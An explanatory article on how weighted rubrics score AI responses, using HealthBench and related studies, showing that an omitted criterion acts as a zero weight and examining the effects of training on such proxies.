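# Criteria missing from AI grading rubrics and the zero weight they receive

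## How a grading rubric turns judgments into a score

A grading rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, for scoring a response to a task. Teachers have long marked essays this way. AI developers adopted rubrics because much of what people ask a large language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to text, such as ChatGPT) has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot check advice about a rash or a job offer. A rubric divides the question of whether an answer is good into smaller questions that a grader can answer yes or no. A quality that no criterion mentions earns no points, even if it matters a great deal to the person who asked.

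The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a statement that is true or false of the response. The weighted checklists now common in AI grading are mostly atomic.

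Who writes the list depends on the task. Physicians write medical rubrics, and other professionals write rubrics for their own fields. For everyday requests, the author may be a crowd worker, someone hired online by the task. Increasingly, the author is a language model. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, summarised in Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3-mini drew up 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from an expert reference answer. People and models also often write rubrics together. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 medical rubrics for Japan by having a model draft the changes and specialists review them. The specialists accepted the model's draft for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. The model tended to add conditions and detail, while the physicians pruned criteria and changed their points.

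### The formula

In a hypothetical case, a user whose mother is ill asks whether to accept a job offer in another city. The rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Points available | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the financial factors | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discusses options for the mother's care | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a clear recommendation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 8 |

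Responses A and B both work through the money and the care, but A then tells the user what to do, while B leaves the choice to the user. A scores 10/10 and B scores 8/10. The rubric has no criterion for respecting the user's right to decide, so B recovers no points for doing so.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric grading, give the formula in general form:

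score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ W₊

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i in points, and vᵢ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. Response B's score is (4 + 4 + 0) ÷ 10, or 0.8.

Penalty criteria have negative weights and describe something a good response would avoid. They lower the numerator when a response meets them and never touch the denominator. A response therefore earns nothing for avoiding an error, and it reaches the full score only by meeting every positive criterion and no negative one. (If a rubric consists of penalties only, W₊ is zero and the division fails. Autorubric then starts the score at 1 and subtracts from there.)

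A penalty can outweigh the points a response earns. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician at once to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the response fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The response, from a medical assistant that Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues sell, mentioned fluids but nothing else on the list, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −0.12. Beginning with the call for help would have raised the score by 0.8, to 17/25 or 0.68, because it would have both earned 10 points and avoided the 10-point penalty.

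Graders usually clip scores to between 0 and 1, but at different stages. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each response's score before averaging. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) allows negative scores for single responses and clips only the average. If two responses score −0.4 and 0.8, clipping before averaging gives 0.4 and clipping afterward gives 0.2, so published averages are comparable only if they were clipped at the same stage.

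The formula is also compensatory, meaning that points from one criterion make up for points lost on another. A response to the job question that ignored the mother's care could still score 6/10. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, instead uses a measure that gives no credit below a threshold of 10.

Someone has to choose the weight of each criterion. In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of rubrics for professional reasoning, experts first chose one of six levels for each criterion, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a whole number within that level's range. The range for "important", for example, is 4 to 7. The full scale runs from −10 to 10 and leaves out zero, which makes sense because a criterion worth no points would add work for the grader without affecting the score.

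### One verdict at a time, or one score for the whole list

The formula requires a verdict on every criterion. The person or model that gives the verdicts is called the judge, and is now usually another language model. A language model can be used as a judge in two ways.

The judge can assess each criterion separately. It receives the user's request, the response and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met"; ordinary software then adds up the results. Rao and Callison-Burch make this the default in Autorubric, with a new call to the judge for every criterion, because a judge that assesses several qualities together tends to let its verdict on one affect another. For example, it may give a fluent answer credit for accuracy. Separate verdicts also allow researchers to measure how reliable each criterion is and see where a response lost points. However, this method requires more calls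 to the judge, so a rubric with eleven criteria takes eleven calls per response.

Separate verdicts are still noisy. Hisada and colleagues had the same judge grade identical responses twice on criteria whose wording and points had not changed, and 7.3% of the verdicts differed.

Alternatively, the judge can see the whole list, weights included, and return one overall score. Wolfe calls this "implicit aggregation" and calls adding up separate verdicts "explicit aggregation". Under implicit aggregation, the stated points only guide the judge, which might take 1 or 5 points off response B for the missing recommendation instead of exactly 2. According to Wolfe, separate scoring gives more control over each weight but needs tuning and can be fragile, while the overall score leaves all of the weighing to the judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* used the overall score in its main method.

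### From measuring models to training them

Developers average a model's rubric scores across all tasks in a benchmark, a fixed set used to compare models, and report the result. They also use rubric scores as the reward in training.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses to many prompts, and a reward function gives each response a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

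As Wolfe recounts, this worked best at first in mathematics and programming, where a program can compute the reward by checking the answer. For open-ended requests, developers relied on a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A rubric can also supply the reward for these requests. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on rubric scores, using about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones, each with its own rubric. If the job-offer rubric were used this way with separate scoring, the model would receive a reward of 1.0 for response A and 0.8 for response B.

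### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics on a large scale. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025). About 85% of the conversations are in English, and most are synthetic. Each ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the reply. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus*, and the standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which grades one criterion at a time.

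Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, but never zero. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that adds 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. They graded the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results against 3,474 of the rubrics, in which about 30% of the criteria were penalties. They also checked the judge, GPT-4.1, on a sample of 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at 0.707, and the physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. The judge did well by this measure, but the physicians' disagreement suggests that whether a response meets a criterion is not always a plain matter of fact.

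Most criteria apply to a single conversation. The exceptions are 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated for critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that 3,671 conversations use them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that some of the 34 share their wording, which leaves 30 distinct texts.

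Every criterion also has a label for one of five categories. The table gives only a partial picture of how the criteria divide among them. It shows the share of criteria in each category in the Japanese adaptation by Hisada and colleagues, and the share of rubrics that Agnoli and colleagues could score in each.

| Category | What it covers | Share of 1,021 criteria (Hisada and colleagues) | Share of 3,474 rubrics (Agnoli and colleagues) |
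|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether all the important information is there | 43% | 84% |
| Accuracy | Whether the content is correct and suitably cautious | 29% | 87% |
| Context awareness | Whether the response fits the user's situation and seeks missing details | 16% | 69% |
| Communication quality | Whether it is clear and pitched at the right level | 7% | 47% |
| Instruction following | Whether it does what the user specified | 4% | 14% |

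Each column covers only part of the benchmark. Hisada and colleagues picked patient-facing conversations across medical specialties. The physicians deleted only 18 criteria and added 10, so the proportions must be close to those of the original rubrics for the same cases. Agnoli and colleagues kept questions in English about health problems and dropped administrative tasks, where instructions about format probably matter more. The shares are of criteria, not points. Even so, the order is much the same in both samples, with completeness and accuracy far ahead. In the second sample, more than half of the rubrics contribute no score for communication.

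OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which draws on clinicians' real chats with models. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to the slides in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). *Position* (2026), a position paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, reports that 150 of the benchmark's 1,135 criteria (13%) were classified as non-clinical, covering matters such as formatting or asking for context. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* cites the benchmark among its evidence of progress, so these scores are already part of how the company presents its products.

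### Why a rubric is explicit aggregation

An overall verdict on a response combines several considerations, each of which needs a weight. When people choose between two responses, they leave those weights unstated, and a reward model trained on thousands of such choices learns them implicitly. Whoever writes a rubric states the weights explicitly, as in the job-offer rubric, which gives care options the same weight as money and twice the weight of a clear recommendation. Anyone can read those weights and object to them. In this broad sense, a rubric is explicit aggregation however the judge scores it, though Wolfe uses the term more narrowly.

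When a rubric is published with its weights, nobody has to estimate them. Rao and Callison-Burch had to do so for a set of chemistry exams, because their data included 1,240 student answers that teaching assistants had marked against 27 criteria, but not the points for each criterion. They estimated the weights statistically by finding the values that best reproduced the assistants' marks. The method worked well here, producing weights close to whole numbers and a nearly perfect fit for three of the four questions.

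The choices written into a rubric have large effects on scores. In one HealthBench conversation about chest pain, a 9-point criterion called for the Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues graded 54 responses written for users in Japan, and none met it. When the criterion named Japan's emergency number (119) instead, 48 met it. Together with the other local corrections to the rubric, this change raised the score of one unchanged response from 0.51 to 0.84.

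Because the criteria were written down, the physicians on the project could also catch mistakes in the original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for sound first-aid instructions. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication, evidently because several physicians had written it and nobody had reconciled their views.

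## When leaving a criterion out equals giving it zero weight

The physicians who adapted HealthBench for Japan could correct its faulty criteria because each one was written down with its points. A value with no criterion of its own also has a weight in the score, and under certain conditions that weight is exactly zero.

Suppose that n values matter to the quality of a response. Value i has the weight wᵢ, and vᵢ is how well the response does on it, from 0 to 1. If quality is a weighted average, then

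quality = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Suppose also that the rubric has criteria for only the first k of these values:

rubric score = (w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Setting the weights wₖ₊₁ to wₙ to zero turns the first formula into the second, because the terms with those weights drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. A response therefore gets the same score whether the rubric omits a criterion or lists it for 0 points.

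Researchers who study choices involving several attributes assume that leaving out a criterion gives it zero weight. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) presents a method for inferring which criteria people use from the choices they make. Each criterion in its formula has a switch set to 1 or 0, and setting it to 0 removes the criterion's whole term from the sum. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, studies how people combine several facts into one judgment and states, as an assumption of the models tested, that an attribute the experimenter does not present has a weight of zero.

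Leaving out a criterion also gives the remaining criteria more weight, because the maximum score is still 1. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, does this on purpose. Of its 129 criteria, 36 apply only to some tasks. When one does not apply, the benchmark divides its weight among the others in its category in proportion to their own weights. This is sensible when the criterion is irrelevant to the task, but the remaining criteria gain weight in the same way when a rubric omits a criterion that matters.

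If m is the share of the total weight that the omitted values should have had, and u is how well the response does on them, then

quality = (1 − m) × rubric score + m × u

If the omitted criteria deserved a share m of the total weight, each listed criterion counts for 1/(1 − m) times what it should. When m is a quarter, each listed criterion counts for a third too much.

### The job-offer rubric with the missing line

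Suppose the author of the job-offer rubric adds a fourth criterion, "Leaves the decision to the user", worth w points. Response B meets it, but Response A does not, because it tells the user what to do. A then scores 10/(10 + w) and B scores (8 + w)/(10 + w).

| Points for "Leaves the decision to the user" | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such criterion | 10/10 = 1.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 | A |
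| w = 1 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 9/11 = 0.82 | A |
| w = 2 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/12 = 0.83 | Tie |
| w = 3 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 11/13 = 0.85 | B |

At w = 1, A wins with or without the criterion, so someone who looked only at the winner could not tell the two rubrics apart. But including the criterion lowers A's score from full marks to 0.91, and the list of verdicts shows where it lost the point. Nothing in A's result suggests a fault when the criterion is left out.

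B started 2 points behind, so it overtakes A only if the new criterion is worth more than 2. In general, leaving out a yes-or-no criterion changes the winner only if its proper weight is larger than the gap on the listed criteria. If there is no gap, any positive weight is enough. For example, suppose a response C recommends taking the job, gives its reasons and adds that the choice belongs to the user. C meets all four criteria, so it scores 1.00 whatever w is. A also scores 1.00 under the original rubric, so the two tie even though only C respects the user's choice.

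The author could also have written the missing line as a penalty that takes w points from a response that makes the decision for the user. A penalty doesn't change the denominator, so A would score (10 − w)/10 and B would stay at 0.80. The scores differ (at w = 3, A gets 0.70 instead of 0.77), but A and B still tie at w = 2, and leaving the line out is still the same as setting w to zero.

### What the equivalence depends on

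The equivalence holds when the score is a sum of weighted points, but some other scoring rules break it. Suppose a response passes if it meets at least three-quarters of the criteria on the list. Response B meets two of the original three and fails. If the author adds "Leaves the decision to the user" for 0 points, B meets three of four and passes. Listing the criterion for zero points and leaving it out give different results because this rule counts every criterion, regardless of its points. For more complicated formulas, the equivalence needs a proof. *PEJWAK* (2026) gives one for its own aggregation rule, which uses a reference value called the self-anchor to calculate each criterion's contribution. A zero-weight criterion changes neither the self-anchor nor the final result.

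A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to measure quality. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, allows one only where preferences are mutually independent, meaning that how strongly someone prefers an option on one criterion does not depend on how the options do on the others. The job-offer case may well violate this. Leaving the decision to the user is valuable after a response has explained the money and the options for care, but much less so in a response that explains neither, where it looks more like a refusal to help.

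There is experimental evidence that people's weights shift in this way. Birnbaum asked 104 students how likely they would be to accept various hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, described by price, risk and effectiveness. Models with constant weights did not fit the answers. The students gave extra weight to whichever attribute was worst. Effectiveness had a relative weight of 0.17 when it was a vaccine's best feature, 0.38 when it was in the middle and 0.59 when it was the worst. If users judge AI responses in the same way, an omitted criterion has no single correct weight to compare with the rubric's zero. The rubric's weight for it is still zero, because that follows from the scoring formula and not from anyone's preferences.

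The equivalence also requires the judge to consider only the listed criteria. If a judge likes response B for its tact and therefore overrates how thoroughly it discusses money, the judge has given tact some weight through the score for another criterion.

Finally, scores on the listed criteria must not be correlated with the omitted value. If they are, the rubric score is still the one that a zero weight would produce, but it may rise or fall with the value. For example, if responses that leave the choice to the user tend to lose the 2 points for a clear recommendation, the rubric indirectly penalizes leaving the choice to the user, even though no criterion mentions it.

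### Faults that resemble an omission

A vague criterion can look like an omission because the value does not appear by name. Suppose the job-offer rubric gave 2 points for "Is respectful of the user's situation". One judge might count leaving the decision to the user as part of being respectful, and another might look only at tone. If judges counted it in one case out of four, the value would be worth half a point on average. The trouble there is an unpredictable weight, and clearer wording would fix it. (Some authors add a broad catch-all criterion on purpose, hoping to cover whatever the other lines miss.)

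A value with an explicit low weight is on the list but has too few points. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric with equal weights for a question about the capital of France. The wrong answer beat the right one, Paris, because it had a heading and a friendly closing. If those two and correctness were the only criteria, the wrong answer would win by 2/3 to 1/3. The paper also describes overlapping criteria, where a response earned credit three times for the same recommendation and beat a response that explained both sides of the question. The proposed remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and use the comparisons to set better weights. This could correct the Paris result, since correctness was on the list. It could not help response B, because the method takes the list as fixed and the list has no criterion for the user's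 choice.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, draw a similar distinction for mathematical optimisation in general, between leaving a value out of a model and putting it in wrongly. They note that the model alone does not show whether an omission was careless or deliberate. In their example, a shirt company chooses a textile factory by minimising cost, and the formula is the same whether or not the company knew about the dangerous working conditions there. A weight of 1 in the job-offer rubric would at least show that the author had thought of the user's choice.

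The third fault is harder to tell from an omission. A rubric may list every value that matters but give no rule for trading one against another. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of two answers to someone who asks how to get to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. Each meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria the first answer meets weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. A rubric that allows both sets of weights supports neither winner. When a judge names a winner anyway, without stating the extra premise that would justify the choice, Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion". The term describes the verdict, and they make no claim about what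 happens inside the model.

To measure this, they built TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions, with five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judges received only an exact statement, for each criterion, of which response did better or whether the two tied. They did not see the responses, so they could not misread them. The instructions set a strict Pareto rule, under which a response won only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each response was better on something, the judge had to answer that the case was undetermined. The instructions explicitly ruled out majority voting and inferring weights.

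Six openly available models, running without extended reasoning, correctly judged all the easy cases, including 2,566 in which one response was ahead under the rule and 289 in which the two were level. On the 1,345 conflicts, however, they picked a winner against instructions at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

Some of these picks depended on which response came first, so Pan and colleagues repeated the test with the two responses swapped. In 577 cases a model chose the same response both times, and each time that response was ahead on more criteria. Equal weighting would give the same result, so these choices matched a trade-off rule that the instructions had expressly forbidden.

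Reasoning largely removed the problem when the rule was explicit. In a separate test of three models with reasoning on, Pan and colleagues found 2 violations in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They then gave a frontier model, GPT-6.1-sol, the actual responses for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the Pareto rule in its instructions, it named no winner in any of the 400 judgments. Without a trade-off rule, it named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) its output included no premise for the choice. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. The conflicts are also artificial, and the percentages are weak evidence of how often judges do this in ordinary use.

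Better reasoning helps a judge follow a trade-off rule, but it cannot supply a rule that the rubric's author left out. Rubrics like HealthBench already have such a rule, because their points determine how criteria trade off against each other. That rule does not cover a value the rubric omits, since the value has no points.

### When a conflict looks like a clear win

With silent value completion, an auditor can still see from the criterion scores that each response is better at something, and can ask why the judge chose one of them. If the rubric leaves out a criterion, the scores may not show that there was a trade-off.

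The job-offer rubric is an example. On its three original criteria, A does as well as B on money and care and better on the recommendation. Decision analysts would say that A dominates B. A therefore wins under the Pareto rule and under any set of positive weights for those three criteria. Once the fourth criterion is added, B also does better on something, so the Pareto rule no longer determines a winner. The conflict existed from the start, but the original rubric had no criterion that could record it.

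A better judge would not prevent this problem. The six models that handled the conflicts badly made no errors on dominance, so they would presumably choose A every time, which is correct under the rubric. Varying the weights would not expose the problem either. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes dominance as likely to be uncommon in practice and recommends that, when one option does dominate another, decision makers ask whether the losing option has some advantage that none of the criteria represents.

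In two collections of human comparisons, a response that wins on at least one listed criterion and loses on none rarely loses overall. The figures come from Pan and colleagues, who collected them to study something else. In HUMAINE, which compares AI conversations, people judged four broad criteria and also named an overall winner. In 22,437 cases, one side won in this way on the criteria and the person had an overall preference. They preferred the other side in 196 of those cases, or 0.9%. In MultiPref, raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and they preferred the response that had lost on their own scores in 16 of 2,707 such cases, or 0.6%.

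These figures suggest that the hard case is rare, but they probably understate how common it is in AI grading. A criterion as broad as helpfulness can cover almost anything a person cares about, including being left to make up their own mind, while one as narrow as "Discusses the financial factors" cannot. The same person also gave both the overall judgment and the scores on each criterion, and someone who prefers a response overall may score it higher on every criterion.

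In rubric grading, the judge is someone other than the user. When Pan and colleagues replaced each MultiPref rater's criterion scores with the average scores of the other three raters, disagreement with the overall preference rose from 0.6% to 28.8% on the same 2,707 cases. Using a single other rater gave similar results, so averaging was not the cause. Part of this gap must come from people reading the same criterion differently, and the gap does not measure omission. Still, a clear win on someone else's scores is much weaker evidence of what a person would prefer than a clear win on their own scores.

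Even with a complete rubric, a judge can miss a conflict between criteria if it misreads one of them. MultiPref contains 23 pairs for which four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Under the explicit Pareto rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments of these pairs. It applied the rule correctly to its own scores each time, but those scores showed no conflict.

### The effective weight of an omitted value

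The zero in the equivalence is a nominal weight. A developer usually wants to know the omitted value's effective weight, which is how the score changes when a response does better on that value.

It follows from the scoring formula. Express the weights of the listed criteria as shares that sum to 1, so that the rubric score is w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ. Let bᵢ be the average change in criterion i when a response improves by one unit on the omitted value. The weights stay fixed, so the average change in the score is

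effective weight = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ

The omitted value has no term of its own, so it affects the score only through the criteria that vary with it. If every bᵢ is zero, its effective weight is also zero.

Take a hypothetical rubric with two criteria, completeness at 0.4 and accuracy at 0.6, and no criterion for conciseness. Suppose that one unit of conciseness, from long-winded to brief, lowers completeness by 0.3 on average because shorter responses leave things out. It also raises accuracy by 0.05, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The effective weight of conciseness is

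0.4 × (−0.3) + 0.6 × 0.05 = −0.12 + 0.03 = −0.09

A concise response therefore scores 0.09 lower on average than a long-winded one, although no criterion mentions length. Leaving conciseness out of the rubric penalizes it, and researchers have measured losses in conciseness after training on rubrics.

The same calculation shows how much weight conciseness would need to repair the rubric. If the author adds it as a criterion with share c of the total, the other weights are multiplied by 1 − c, and the effective weight of conciseness becomes c − 0.09 × (1 − c). This is positive only if c is above roughly 0.083, so a criterion added to a 10-point rubric would need more than 0.9 points. Explicit low weights can therefore mislead too, since a conciseness criterion worth half a point would still have an effective weight of about −0.04.

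The sum is positive when an omitted value is positively correlated with the listed ones. Suppose a rubric has no criterion for citing sources, but responses that cite sources are more accurate by 0.5 on average. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6, citing sources has an effective weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, more than many listed criteria have. This kind of omission may do little harm, at least while the link with accuracy lasts.

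The bᵢ are averages over a particular set of responses. If the responses are padded, a writer can shorten them without losing substance, so completeness barely changes and the effective weight of conciseness rises to +0.03. If they are already tight, every cut removes something that a criterion rewards. In the job-offer rubric, with only A and B to compare, the response that leaves the decision to the user gives no recommendation, so leaving the decision to the user has an effective weight of 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. If half of the responses that left the decision to the user also gave a recommendation, as C does, the figure would be −0.1. Better-written responses can therefore change the effective weight while the rubric stays the same.

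### Judges whose overall impression leaks into single criteria

So far the judge has reported each criterion correctly. Real judges also respond to things that no criterion mentions. If one unit of the omitted value shifts the verdict on criterion i by lᵢ even though the response meets the criterion no better than before, the effective weight becomes

w₁(b₁ + l₁) + w₂(b₂ + l₂) + … + wₖ(bₖ + lₖ)

Suppose the judge in the conciseness example favors brief responses and scores them 0.05 higher on both criteria. The effective weight rises from −0.09 to −0.04. With a shift of 0.12, it would be +0.03.

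Psychologists call this kind of leakage the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on it in human raters going back to 1920. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the effect in 12 language models that marked 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality and the judge's severity, the average correlation between a judge's five marks was still 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

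Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper models mark each competency in a separate call. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Separate calls are therefore worth making, but they did not remove the effect. Human markers show it too. On two sets of English essays, the more halo-prone of two trained human raters had a halo at least as strong as any model's. Sunkavalli considers the comparison between models and people unresolved because the result depends heavily on the essays and the model's calibration.

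Leakage can be greater when the judge also gives an overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to name an overall winner. It tested how well the five criterion scores, including their squares and products, could predict the overall verdict. On average, about 55% of the variation remained unexplained, with 26% for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Most pairs of criterion scores were also barely distinct, with correlations above 0.93. Conciseness was an exception. The judges scored it separately but gave it almost no weight in the overall verdict, even though it was on the rubric.

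The experiment shows that the listed criteria do not control the overall verdict, but it does not identify what does. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) interprets the unexplained variation as the influence of factors outside the rubric. However, partly random verdicts would also leave variation unexplained, and repeated gradings of identical responses do differ, so the unexplained part may not come entirely from unlisted values.

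Surface features are one candidate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, cite earlier findings that judges react to length, format and register when they should not. In their tests on five public datasets, simple predictors that used only the surface form of two responses reproduced between 55% and 67% of the preferences, some of which were human votes. But good responses often look different from bad ones, so a predictor's success doesn't show that the judge or voter relied on appearance.

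Other results suggest that unlisted qualities leak little into scores when the listed criteria are specific. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small and large models graded exam answers with detailed rubrics. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and longer answers gained no advantage. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that none of 21 judges favoured longer responses much, though it used only one rubric for comparing pairs. A judge's overall impression can sway a verdict on "Communicates clearly" much more easily than one on "Names two travel options". The amount of leakage therefore probably depends as much on the wording of the listed criteria as on the judge.

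A rubric author who omits conciseness therefore sets its nominal weight to zero but does not control its effective weight. In the example, the effective weight was −0.09 with a strictly accurate judge and +0.03 with one that favored brevity. Replacing the first judge with the second would turn a penalty on concise responses into a small bonus, even if the rubric stayed the same.

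## What training on a rubric does to an omitted value

When a rubric omits a value, benchmark scores based on the rubric may be wrong, but training on it changes the model itself. If a response can gain points by giving up some of the omitted value, the model tends to learn to give it up. When the value's effective weight is negative, training steadily pushes the model away from it.

Training on the job-offer rubric would make responses like A, which tells the user what to do, more common and responses like B, which leaves the decision open, rarer. Response C, which makes a recommendation but leaves the choice to the user, gets the same score as A, so the reward favors neither. Whether the model ends up writing more responses like A or like C probably depends on how often it wrote each kind before training.

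### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain assumptions optimisation drives everything the objective leaves out to its lowest possible level. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each of them. An AI system optimises a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of these attributes. The theorem assumes that:

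- The attributes share limited resources. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and every attribute uses up some of the room, so lowering one always makes it possible to raise another.
- Each attribute k has a minimum, bₖ.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing, meaning that more of any attribute it includes always raises it.
- The optimisation converges, so that the world settles at a point s* where the proxy is as high as it can be.

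It follows that s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy omits.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose optimisation has finished in a state where an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly does not affect the proxy, but it frees some resources. Using those resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes would raise the proxy. The original state therefore did not maximise the proxy, so optimisation had not finished.

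Reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, since the person may lose less from the omitted attribute than they gain from the others. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the person's overall loss can be arbitrarily large. If, for every level of utility, all attributes stay within finite bounds across the possible states that give the person at least that much utility, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, requiring finite bounds means that gains in one attribute cannot make up for unlimited losses in another.

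Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement would raise both to about 7.1 and cut the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and later dropped below its starting level. This happened with every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

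For a rubric, the limited resource could be the length of the response or the reader's attention, but the other assumptions fit less well. A yes-or-no criterion adds nothing more to the score once the response meets it, so a model that already earns full marks can't raise its score by sacrificing more of an omitted value. Some values also take up little room, as in Response C, which needs only one sentence to leave the choice to the user. And developers stop training long before the model reaches the best possible score. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the pressure on an omitted value, but not how far a real training run will push it.

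### Proxies that leave nothing out

The danger remains even when the list of values is complete. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade those attributes off at the wrong rates. They were responding to Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered too narrow a class of proxies.

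Optimising such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. But the frontier can include states that people would hate. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a state worth η or less if and only if the frontier contains such a state. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but for some ways of valuing both, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

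This weakens the contrast between an omitted value and one with an explicit low weight, since both can end up at the minimum. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute, while Cross and colleagues prove only that a bad proxy exists among those that omit nothing. They stress that they have not estimated how likely such a proxy is to arise.

### How much a low weight helps

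Suppose a model has 100 units of effort to divide between two values, x and y, and must spend at least 1 unit on each. The true value of the result is 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln y. The logarithms make the first few units spent on either value count for much more than later ones. The table shows what happens when the model maximises a score that puts various weights on y and the rest on x. One version of the score also uses logarithms, and the other is linear, so every unit spent on a given value counts the same.

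| Weight on y in the score | Effort on x and y, logarithmic score | True value | Effort on x and y, linear score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (omitted) | 99 and 1 | 3.22 | 99 and 1 | 3.22 |
| 0.05 | 95 and 5 | 3.67 | 99 and 1 | 3.22 |
| 0.30 (true weight) | 70 and 30 | 3.99 | 99 and 1 | 3.22 |

With the logarithmic score, giving y a weight of 0.05, a sixth of its true weight, recovers 58% of the loss caused by omitting y. With the linear score, the same weight recovers nothing. Each unit of effort raises that score more when spent on x, so y stays at its floor for any weight below a half, including its true weight. The advantage of a low weight over no weight therefore depends on diminishing returns in the score.

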